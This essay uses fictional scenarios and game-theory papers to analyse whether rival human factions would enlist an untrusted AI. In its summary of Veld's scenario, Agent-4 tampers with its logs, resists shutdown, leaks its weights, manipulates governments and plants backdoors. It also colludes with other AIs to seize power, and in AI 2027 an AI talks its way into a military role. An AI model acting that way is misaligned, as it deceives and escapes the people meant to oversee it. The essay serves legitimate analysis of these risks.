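# When rival factions each fear the other will enlist an untrusted AI first

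## Two rivals and an AI that neither trusts

When two human factions are in conflict, an AI system that neither trusts may be able to decide who wins. Each faction has a reason to refuse its help, since an AI with its own aims could turn on both of them once it had enough influence. But each also has a reason to accept, since the other might accept first. If both accept, both face that danger, possibly without improving their chances against each other. The problem of avoiding this outcome resembles older ones about poison gas, the bombing of cities and the hiring of mercenaries, where a side's restraint depended largely on what it expected its enemy to do.

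### A fictional offer

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by Steven Veld, gives a detailed account of how the choice could arise. It was published in January 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit AI research foundation that also proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at every mental task) to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Veld wanted to see what would follow if he changed two main assumptions of an earlier story, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues: in his version, several American companies are almost level in the AI race, and a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers meant it to have) resists its own shutdown. He uses the dates as a storytelling device and does not offer 2027 as his team's median forecast for superhuman AI.

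In Veld's story, the most capable American model, Agent-4, has long-term goals that conflict with its makers' goals. Researchers grow suspicious, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The tests are mostly inconclusive because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts doubt on Elara-3 in return. The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders its maker to terminate it. By then, Chinese hackers have stolen a copy with Agent-4's covert help, and that copy has sent its weights (the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run it) to machines around the world. In November 2027, Agent-4 posts the weights publicly and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries.

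Agent-4 concedes that the leaders have grounds not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It says Washington wants a world of client states and is less than a year from superintelligence. Agent-4 offers technology that would put their countries on level terms for now. It promises that they will see everything it does and can shut it down, and warns that those who decline will soon fall behind those who accept. To leaders who seem open to it, Agent-4 also mentions personal political gain.

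The offer is aimed at governments with no comparable AI of their own. The United States and China had both stopped running Agent-4, but each had another strong model to use instead, so they had less to lose by refusing.

In response, Washington threatens to publicly condemn any government that harbours Agent-4, expel its diplomats and restrict trade with it. Its rival offer gives governments that refuse Agent-4 a share in 15% of America's AI computing power and access to a version of Elara-3 far stronger than the public one, provided they let American auditors search their large data centres for traces of Agent-4. The United States opens its own data centres to the same inspection and gives its closest allies votes on some of the highest-stakes decisions about AI development.

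Washington's closest allies quickly accept its offer, and a number of other countries follow. Over a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, because borrowed computing power would leave them dependent on Washington, whereas they can run Agent-4 themselves. The offer also doesn't guarantee access to later, stronger models.

They begin cautiously, with low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 then secretly strengthens hackers, terrorists and criminal syndicates. Some governments bring it into cyberdefence and policing, and crime falls sharply. As tension with the United States rises, many put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. In countries that don't, it plants backdoors in whatever military software it can reach. Even so, Agent-4 and its ally, a Chinese model named Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that chance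 depends on their ability to turn humans against each other.

In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two misaligned AIs see no world war coming, so they settle with Elara-3. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The White House knows these terms, but the governments hosting Agent-4 hear only of an arms control treaty, which shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for some months. In the decades that follow, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their AIs have betrayed them,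 and the remaining countries join a world government under American leadership. The governments that hosted Agent-4 get the pause in American AI development that they had demanded, but little else of what Agent-4 had promised them.

None of this is evidence that real governments would act the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the earlier story, comments in the AI Futures Project's scenario that the upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He adds that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, but the exercises are weak support because players do not bear the consequences and the group itself runs the game. Veld finds it plausible that a treaty would hold and also plausible that it would collapse into world war. He says he wrote about the treaty that holds largely because it was easier to model.

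The scenario is more useful for showing how Agent-4 can find a host that doesn't trust it, as long as the host distrusts someone else more. Agent-4 also appeals to governments partly because of what other countries might do. A government that would happily refuse it if everyone else did has to consider that its neighbours might accept.

### The same fear in *AI 2027*

The worry already appears in *AI 2027*, Veld's starting point. In the August 2027 chapter, a small group of American officials draws up plans for an AI that goes rogue, though they think it unlikely. Intelligence agencies worry most that such an AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Nobody is sure how to prevent this, and officials settle for an emergency shutdown system in data centres where something looks suspicious. That might stop an AI from leaving, but it doesn't make an adversary less willing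 to take one in. Diplomats also sketch an arms control treaty under which both countries might halt research if either found evidence of AIs going rogue. But officials prefer to lengthen America's lead, and Chinese overtures fail.

Two months later in the story, a committee of government and company representatives hears arguments that it should stop using Agent-4. The evidence against the model is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese project is two months behind. In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor then persuades American commanders that China is using its own AI to build terrifying new weapons, and they put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop and give the successor a military role. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument.

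Fear of the rival is only part of the explanation there. Before the military build-up, a frightened Chinese leadership offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The American company's leaders argue to the President against stopping while they are winning, and he agrees. A faction that is ahead may press on because it expects to win, in which case reassurance about the rival's intentions would not change its mind.

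The two stories share authors and assumptions, so their agreement does not count as independent support. *AI 2027* is still a guess, though a considered one informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and expert feedback from over 100 people.

### Who counts as a faction, and what counts as enlisting

The problem can arise without superpowers or drone swarms, so the terms used here are general. A *faction* is any human side in a conflict, such as a state, a party to a civil war, a political bloc or a company. An *untrusted AI* is an AI system whose users have reason to suspect, and cannot rule out, that it pursues its own aims.

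That definition depends on what the users can know, so an AI with good aims can still be untrusted. Veld makes Elara-3, for example, honest and largely aligned, yet for weeks its own government cannot rule out that it is deceptive and misaligned, and runs it only under extreme control protocols. Foreign governments presumably had even less evidence. For many of them, the AI that Washington presented as a safe alternative to an untrusted one was probably also untrusted, and it was backed by a government they disliked.

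To *enlist* an untrusted AI is to accept its help against a human rival in a role that gives it real influence over the outcome. *Restraint* is declining to do so. Under these definitions, countries enlisted Agent-4 when they let it aim their missiles, but not when they tried it out on low-stakes tasks. Using it for cyberdefence falls somewhere in between. The governments in the story went from low-stakes tasks to missile targeting within weeks, and Veld describes no moment at which any of them decided to enlist it.

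### Four outcomes and three games

Two factions that can each enlist the AI or hold back face four possible outcomes: only the first faction enlists it, only the second does, both do, or neither does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, classifies such situations by how each side ranks the outcomes.

A faction's decision depends mostly on two comparisons. If its rival holds back, would the faction rather be the only one to enlist the AI or hold back too? If its rival enlists the AI, would the faction rather enlist it as well or hold back and face the AI unaided?

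In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each faction does better by enlisting the AI whether or not its rival does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual enlistment. Learning the rival's plans does not help, because a faction certain that its rival would hold back would still enlist and get its best outcome. If the factions choose only once and consider only their own payoffs, both enlist.

An *assurance game* (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma) differs only in that restraint is the better response to a restrained rival. Enlisting the AI is still the better response to a rival that enlists it. Mutual restraint is then stable because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual enlistment is also stable, since a faction that stopped alone would give the other the advantage. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side believes about the other, so two factions that both want restraint can still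 fail to reach it.

It is also possible that restraint is best whatever the rival does. A faction in that position would refuse the AI even after its rival had accepted, because a second acceptance would add more danger than it took away in disadvantage. Fear that the rival will move first then gives no reason to move at all. (The one remaining combination, in which each side would enlist only if the other did not, is the game of chicken.)

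Much of the disagreement about untrusted AIs is over which of these games the factions are playing. The factions may also disagree about this, with one seeing a prisoner's dilemma and the other an assurance game.

### A worked example

Numbers make the comparisons easier to follow. The ones below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Let victory over the rival be worth 100 to a faction and defeat 0. If neither faction enlists the AI, or if both do, each has an even chance of winning. If only one enlists it, that faction wins 90% of the time. Whenever anyone enlists the AI, there is a 10% chance that it turns on everyone, which is worth −L to each faction, where L is the *shared loss*. Betrayal by the AI is exactly as bad as defeat by the rival if L is 0, and as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory if L is 100.

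Each payoff is a probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. If neither faction enlists the AI, each payoff is half of 100, or 50. If one faction enlists it alone, there is a 90% chance that the AI behaves and, if it does, a 90% chance that the faction wins. This gives 81, and subtracting a tenth of L for the risk that the AI misbehaves leaves 81 − 0.1L. The rival bears the same risk but has only a 10% chance of winning if the AI behaves, so its payoff is 9 − 0.1L. If both enlist it, each has even odds of winning if the AI behaves, so each payoff is 45 − 0.1L.

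| Payoff to a faction | Rival restrains itself | Rival enlists the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faction restrains itself | 50 | 9 − 0.1L |
| Faction enlists the AI | 81 − 0.1L | 45 − 0.1L |

When L = 100, a faction whose rival holds back gets 71 by enlisting the AI and 50 by holding back too. If the rival enlists, the faction gets 35 by also enlisting and −1 by holding back. Enlisting is better in both cases, but if both factions enlist they get 35 each instead of 50, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If L rises to 400 because the factions think the AI's betrayal would be worse, and nothing else changes, a faction that enlists alone gets only 41, which is less than the 50 from mutual restraint. If its rival enlists, enlisting is still better, at 5 compared with −31. Each faction now does best by matching its rival, which makes this an assurance game.

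In the right-hand column, by contrast, where the rival has enlisted, enlisting is better by 36 points however large L is. The factions already face the full 10% danger, and the second one to enlist adds nothing to it. With these numbers, then, no value of L produces the game in which restraint is always best.

That assumption is debatable. In Veld's story, each additional host gives Agent-4 more computing power, more access to weapons and more officials to manipulate, so the danger should grow with each one. Even a modest increase could change a faction's best choice. At L = 400, if a second enlistment raised the chance of betrayal from 10% to anything above 18%, a faction would do better not to enlist the AI even if its rival already had. At L = 100, the chance would have to rise above 34%.

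The example also simplifies by assuming that the factions are equally strong, that neither has a safer AI to fall back on, and that both agree on the size of L. None of these assumptions holds in the AI Futures scenario, where Washington has Elara-3 and the countries that accept Agent-4 have nothing comparable. The 10% in the table happens to match the chance of takeover that Veld's AIs give themselves, but both figures are invented.

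## The case that each side will enlist the AI first

The pessimistic case is easiest to see in the worked example when L = 0, so that betrayal by the AI is no worse than defeat. Enlisting the AI then raises a faction's payoff from 50 to 81 if its rival does not enlist it, and from 9 to 45 if its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both factions enlist the AI and each gets 45, although each would get 50 if neither enlisted it.

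The factions get nothing in return for the five points they lose, since two factions with the same help are as evenly matched as two with none. The loss grows with L, but the temptation to enlist the AI persists over a wide range of values. At L = 300, each faction gets 15 points instead of 50 if both enlist the AI, yet a faction that expects its rival to hold back still does slightly better by enlisting it, with 51 points instead of 50.

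### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an early mathematical version of the argument. It appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Armstrong and colleagues model several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus care, wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

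A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. This corresponds to L = 0 in the worked example, and e = 0.5 corresponds to L = 100.

A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, these effects balance when each team chooses a care level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or total safety if that figure is 1 or more. With maximum enmity and μ = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its victory more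 dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only unskilled teams cut corners in that case, and an unskilled team is unlikely to win against many others.

Knowing a rival's progress can also make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the model's formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any skill levels, 33% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when each knows both. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in precautions might decide the race, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to think so. With less enmity, knowing both skill levels can be safer than knowing only one's own, but knowing neither is still safest.

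A faction that enlists an AI it cannot check similarly trades safety for advantage. Spying on its rival might therefore make it less cautious if it learns that the contest is close.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to states competing over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a *rivalry coefficient*, ψ:

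Security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

If safety work slows capability growth, a state that pauses to make its AI safer loses security whenever its rival keeps going. Catalini and colleagues conclude that both states will reduce safety to the lowest workable level, and they call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whatever the value of the coefficient ψ, each state does best by increasing its own capability, because it doesn't control the other's. The coefficient determines how much security they gain if both do so. Suppose each adds 10 points of capability by neglecting safety. If ψ = 1, their security is unchanged and their AIs are more dangerous. If ψ = 0.5, each gains 5 points of security, and the race is a mistake only if the extra danger outweighs that gain.

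But that danger does not appear in the formula. Catalini and colleagues describe strategic defeat as an immediate risk and misalignment as a future one. Their conclusion therefore fits governments that give far more weight to defeat, and would be weaker for one that feared both equally.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025), a finance researcher, argues that even a very large catastrophe would not necessarily stop the race. Tan released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

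He considers two states that can each deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the follower receives a share S and the leader the rest. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of D, regardless of which one deployed it. The leader also pays a cost, I. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

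Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state will want to go first once leading is worth more than following. To find that point, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is on both sides of the equation, so it cancels out. What remains is the *preemption threshold*, the value of V above which each state wants to deploy first:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D is not in the formula, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the states deploy.

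For example, suppose the AI is 90% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 9 and the follower gets none of the prize. The preemption threshold is then 10. If the prize is worth 15 and D is 90, the leader expects to gain 13.5 from the prize, lose 9 to the risk of catastrophe and lose another 9 to deployment costs, for a total of −4.5. The follower expects −9. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the AI, but leading is still better than following by 4.5. If D is 900, the payoffs are −85.5 and −90, and the difference is still 4.5.

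Tan also calculates a *survival threshold*, above which the leader expects to gain from deployment even after allowing for the catastrophe. This is (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), or 20 in the example when D = 90. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*, where each state hurries to deploy an AI that it expects to make it worse off. A worse catastrophe widens this region. Raising D to 900 moves the survival threshold up to 110 but leaves the preemption threshold at 10.

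Tan's stated condition for a suicide region to exist doesn't follow from these formulas. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives from them the condition D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the winner takes everything, S is 0, and any risk of catastrophe is enough to create one.

The position is worse if each state thinks it would be more careful than the other. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, because each believes it can reduce the danger by deploying first. Tan calls this extra incentive the *saviour premium* and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example with D = 90, a state that thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80% has a saviour premium of 9. That offsets its entire expected loss from deploying, so it would want to deploy first however little the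 AI was worth.

Tan concludes that *warning shots*, disasters that do not threaten human survival, will not deter the race. One of his examples is an AI that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid. Governments might respond by raising their estimates of D, but this would leave the preemption threshold unchanged, or lower it if there is a saviour premium. He makes an exception for a disaster so severe that governments change the payoffs themselves.

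This seems too strong, because a warning shot could also change governments' estimates of π. An AI that probably won't work safely is less worth enlisting, and π does not cancel out. If both states lowered their estimate from 90% to 45%, the preemption threshold in the example would double to 20. Tan's argument covers governments that learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

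### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan does not expect voluntary pauses to work, since they leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes two ways of changing them.

One is a private liability that falls only on the state that deploys first. That state would deposit a large sum in advance, for instance with an independent custodian, and would forfeit it for deploying an AI without independent safety certification. This cost does not cancel out, because the follower doesn't face it. Tan finds that in a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2D would make the leader wait until deployment benefited the two states combined. In the example with D = 90, this raises the preemption threshold from 10 to 30. A liability of D would raise it to 20, which is enough to close the suicide region as he defines it.

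Tan acknowledges that no state could put up twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for severe but survivable failures, and that smaller sums would still discourage some unsafe deployments. But a state might accept forfeiting the money if it expected to lose its sovereignty by coming second.

His other remedy is a treaty requiring the leader to give the follower part of the gains from a successful AI, which would make coming second less frightening. The share needed to delay deployment until it benefits the two states together rises with D. In the example, it is a third when D = 90 and about 48% when D = 900. An equal split would remove the incentive to go first. Sharing is easier to imagine for commercial profits than for victory in a war, where the losing side would have to trust the winner to give up much of what it had won.

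Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while neither state is close to deployment. Later, it could speed the race up, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe AI of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

Kapelko objects that these remedies all need an outside authority that can compel states, and there is no world government to provide one. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary intermediary that would arrange cooperation between AI developers and spend its fees on safety research. But this would also fail if the research made AI more capable as well as safer.

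### When the rival's advance is a given

Tan's main result depends on the assumption that the rival will accelerate. A state in his model compares leading with following, and somebody deploys the AI in both cases. He says he treats the rival's acceleration as the default rather than a choice the state could deter, because he is modelling a race that has already begun.

The same cancellation explains why L made no difference in the worked example once the rival had enlisted the AI. If the rival holds back, L does not cancel, because the other side can avoid the danger entirely by holding back too. That is why a large enough shared loss can favour restraint in other models, including the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

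Two sides can still face a prisoner's dilemma when restraint is an option. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose to pause or advance, and it ranks advancing while the other pauses above a mutual pause, even after allowing for catastrophe. The model assumes this ranking, so it isn't evidence about whether real governments face a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether a rival's advance is inevitable is partly a factual question. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into racing. If they are right, an American government that relied on Tan's result would help bring about the advance that the result assumes is inevitable.

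The pessimistic case can hold even if the rival's advance is uncertain. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology and respond when the other stops. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond a certain point, which comes sooner when the danger is greater. In Tan's basic model, a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment. But if the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind and remain exposed to the danger from its rival's work until the rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the race always ends in disaster if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational enough to stop. Two factions that could enlist an AI in secret may face the same problem.

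### If the danger is too small to matter

Some people would deny that the AI is dangerous enough to justify refusing its help. For them, the main risk is losing to the rival. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, quote several statements that put winning first. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

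None of these statements includes an estimate of how likely an AI is to turn on its users. A person could agree with them because betrayal seems improbable, or because defeat by the rival seems just as bad. If defeat is just as bad, L is 0, but both factions still lose five points when both enlist the AI. They lose nothing if the AI is certain not to betray them. A faction then gets 90 by enlisting it alone, 50 if both or neither do, and 10 if only the rival does. There is no shared loss to avoid in that case, and refusing the AI's help only makes defeat more likely.

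A small chance of betrayal barely changes this unless the shared loss is enormous. If the chance were 1% instead of 10%, L would have to exceed 3,910 for a faction sure of its rival's restraint to do better by holding back too. The harm from betrayal, beyond that of defeat, would have to be about 39 times the difference between victory and defeat. People who think human extinction is a possible result may accept a figure that high, but anyone who expects a damaging but recoverable failure will not.

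Doubts about how powerful AI will become can weaken the case for enlisting it. A weak AI would be less able to turn on its users, but also less useful against a rival. If being the only side to enlist the AI raised a faction's chance of victory only from 50% to 55%, and the chance of betrayal stayed at 10%, its payoff at L = 0 would be 49.5, slightly less than the 50 from mutual restraint. The case is strongest for someone who thinks the AI is powerful enough to decide the contest and unlikely to betray its users.

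Only one faction has to consider the danger negligible for both to enlist the AI. That faction will enlist it whatever its rival does. The other may take the danger seriously, but abstaining no longer protects it from the AI. It now gets 45 − 0.1L if it enlists the AI too and 9 − 0.1L if it doesn't.

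## The case that a shared danger makes restraint rational

An AI strong enough to defeat a faction's rival may also be strong enough to defeat the faction. Several writers conclude that two well-informed rivals would be in an assurance game, where the obstacle to restraint is distrust.

### What a race already assumes

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the shared danger of a race to build superintelligence makes restraint rational. It borrows two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. One is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

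A race could lead to war, because a government that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has a reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first. It might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The rival could try to hide its project, but that would be hard with so much energy and hardware involved. The government might also hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a race too close to leave time for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues think a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

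Loss of control is another danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for others to copy or stop it. But improving that quickly would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. If they are right, the AIs most tempting to use are also the hardest to control.

Even an obedient AI could be dangerous to the country that built it. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup easier.

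A faction faces these dangers even if it enlists an AI it didn't build. The risk of a coup falls mainly on the faction that enlists the AI, so it remains a reason for restraint when the rival has enlisted the AI too. In the worked example, a loss of more than 36 points to the enlisting faction alone would make restraint the better choice even then, whatever the value of L.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with a game in which each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. Katzke and Futerman think a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make each country hold back if it expects the other to.

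Whether a shared danger makes restraint rational depends on the size of the danger. In the worked example, the factions are still in a prisoner's dilemma at L = 100, even though a 10% chance of betrayal is hardly negligible.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might race despite the danger. In their example, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Building first is then less risky. But if the United States thought the chance of China building one was below 10%, holding back would be less risky.

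### Changing the payoffs one at a time

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the prisoner's dilemma they think supporters of racing have in mind, then revise its payoffs in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs is meant to matter.

| Payoff to a country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
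| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the case for restraint, a mutual race is worth less because there are several independent routes to catastrophe, and making AI do what its users intend would remove only one. People could still misuse an obedient AI, or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. Racing would also make safety research less useful, because discovering that an AI is dangerous helps little if competition keeps everyone using it. If a race doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaced it.

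The payoff for racing alone is lower because a small lead may not be decisive, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. The payoff for mutual restraint is higher because of the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and enforceable agreements, and possibly of deterrence. This produces an assurance game, in which each side does best to show restraint if it expects the other to do the same.

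The first step leaves racing the better choice whatever the other country does. It lowers the payoff only when both countries race, although a country racing alone would presumably face many of the same risks. If those risks brought the payoff for racing alone below 3, the game would already be an assurance game, even if winning gave a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that situation unrealistic, because no country is guaranteed to race and one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, though it would strengthen their case.

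### How large the danger has to be

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for mutual restraint to be stable. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both lose c if either accelerates.

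A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't increases its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. The expected gain is:

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

In the worked example, the same comparison gives a threshold of L = 310. Enlisting the AI alone raises a faction's chance of victory from 50% to 90% if the AI behaves, a gain of 40 points. The 10% chance of betrayal reduces that gain by 9 points (a tenth of 90) plus a tenth of L, which cancels it when L is 310. Above that, enlisting the AI alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

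*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result for a side that is certain to win if it builds AI alone. Compared with a world where nobody builds AI, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, restraint becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

In that model, the fear of defeat has no effect on the point at which the game changes, because a side risks defeat only if its rival builds AI. But in a war, factions that both refuse the AI's help still have to fight each other, and one of them may lose. The worse that defeat would be, the more tempting it is to enlist the AI, even if the rival is certain to hold back.

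Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for several rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. Restraint can be rational even in a prisoner's dilemma if these interim benefits are larger when both countries hold back than when one accelerates alone. Suppose accelerating alone brings a net gain of 20 points when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, the interim benefits of restraint must be at least 2.2 points larger per round, and if it is 50%, at least 20. But a country that accelerates might well do better in the meantime because it would have stronger AI, and the interim benefits would then make restraint harder.

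### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and colleagues, presents a model in which a country's restraint can reduce the danger even when its rival races. Two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance of keeping its AI under control, while one that pauses and still wins is certain to keep control. The 15% risk of losing control is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers.

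A country that wins the race safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −C. The other variables are the gap between the countries' capabilities and technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, small differences in capability or speed usually decide the race.

Let P be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, and B = (1 − s)/σ the boost from racing. A country does better to pause against a *pausing* rival if:

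C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

It does better to pause against a *racing* rival if:

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

For evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, P is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. Payoffs on either side of them look like this:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
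| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish three worlds by the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the value of victory. In *Preemption*, the ratio is below about 1.6, and both countries race. In *Trust*, it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and each country pauses only if it expects the other to. In *Safe Harmony*, it is above 8.9, and each pauses regardless.

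These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. They drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W falls to 0.7, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if σ doubles to 0.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubt favours restraint. But one country always wins in their formulas, so σ seems closer to a measure of luck.

The remaining world, *Subversion*, appears when one country is well ahead. In one example, the leader wins 88% of the time if both countries make the same choice. If it pauses while the other races, it still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%. The country behind has more to gain from racing, which raises its chance of beating a paused leader from 12% to 38%. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader always does better to pause and the country behind always does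 better to race. Both pause if C is higher and race if it is lower.

Roussel and colleagues think restraint is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But none of this shows how governments weigh the risk of catastrophe against winning the AI race. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

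### From building an AI to accepting its help

Roussel and colleagues' model is about building superintelligence, so its thresholds don't apply directly to a faction deciding whether to accept an AI's help. When W = 1, a value of 1 on the model's measure of catastrophe, C, is the same as L = 100. The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 would then be about L = 160 and L = 890.

In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence safely, but a faction that refuses an untrusted AI doesn't get a safer one unless it has an alternative, such as Elara-3 in Veld's story. The race also ends as soon as one country succeeds, whereas two factions can each enlist an AI and keep fighting. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that lost the race might still build its own AI, which could change both the danger and the best choice.

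If only the winning side's AI could turn on everyone, a faction's restraint would similarly reduce the danger, because the faction might win without the AI's help. In the worked example, though, it would have only a 10% chance of beating a rival that had enlisted the AI. Its restraint would reduce the danger from 10% to 9%, and would be the better choice only if L were above 3,500.

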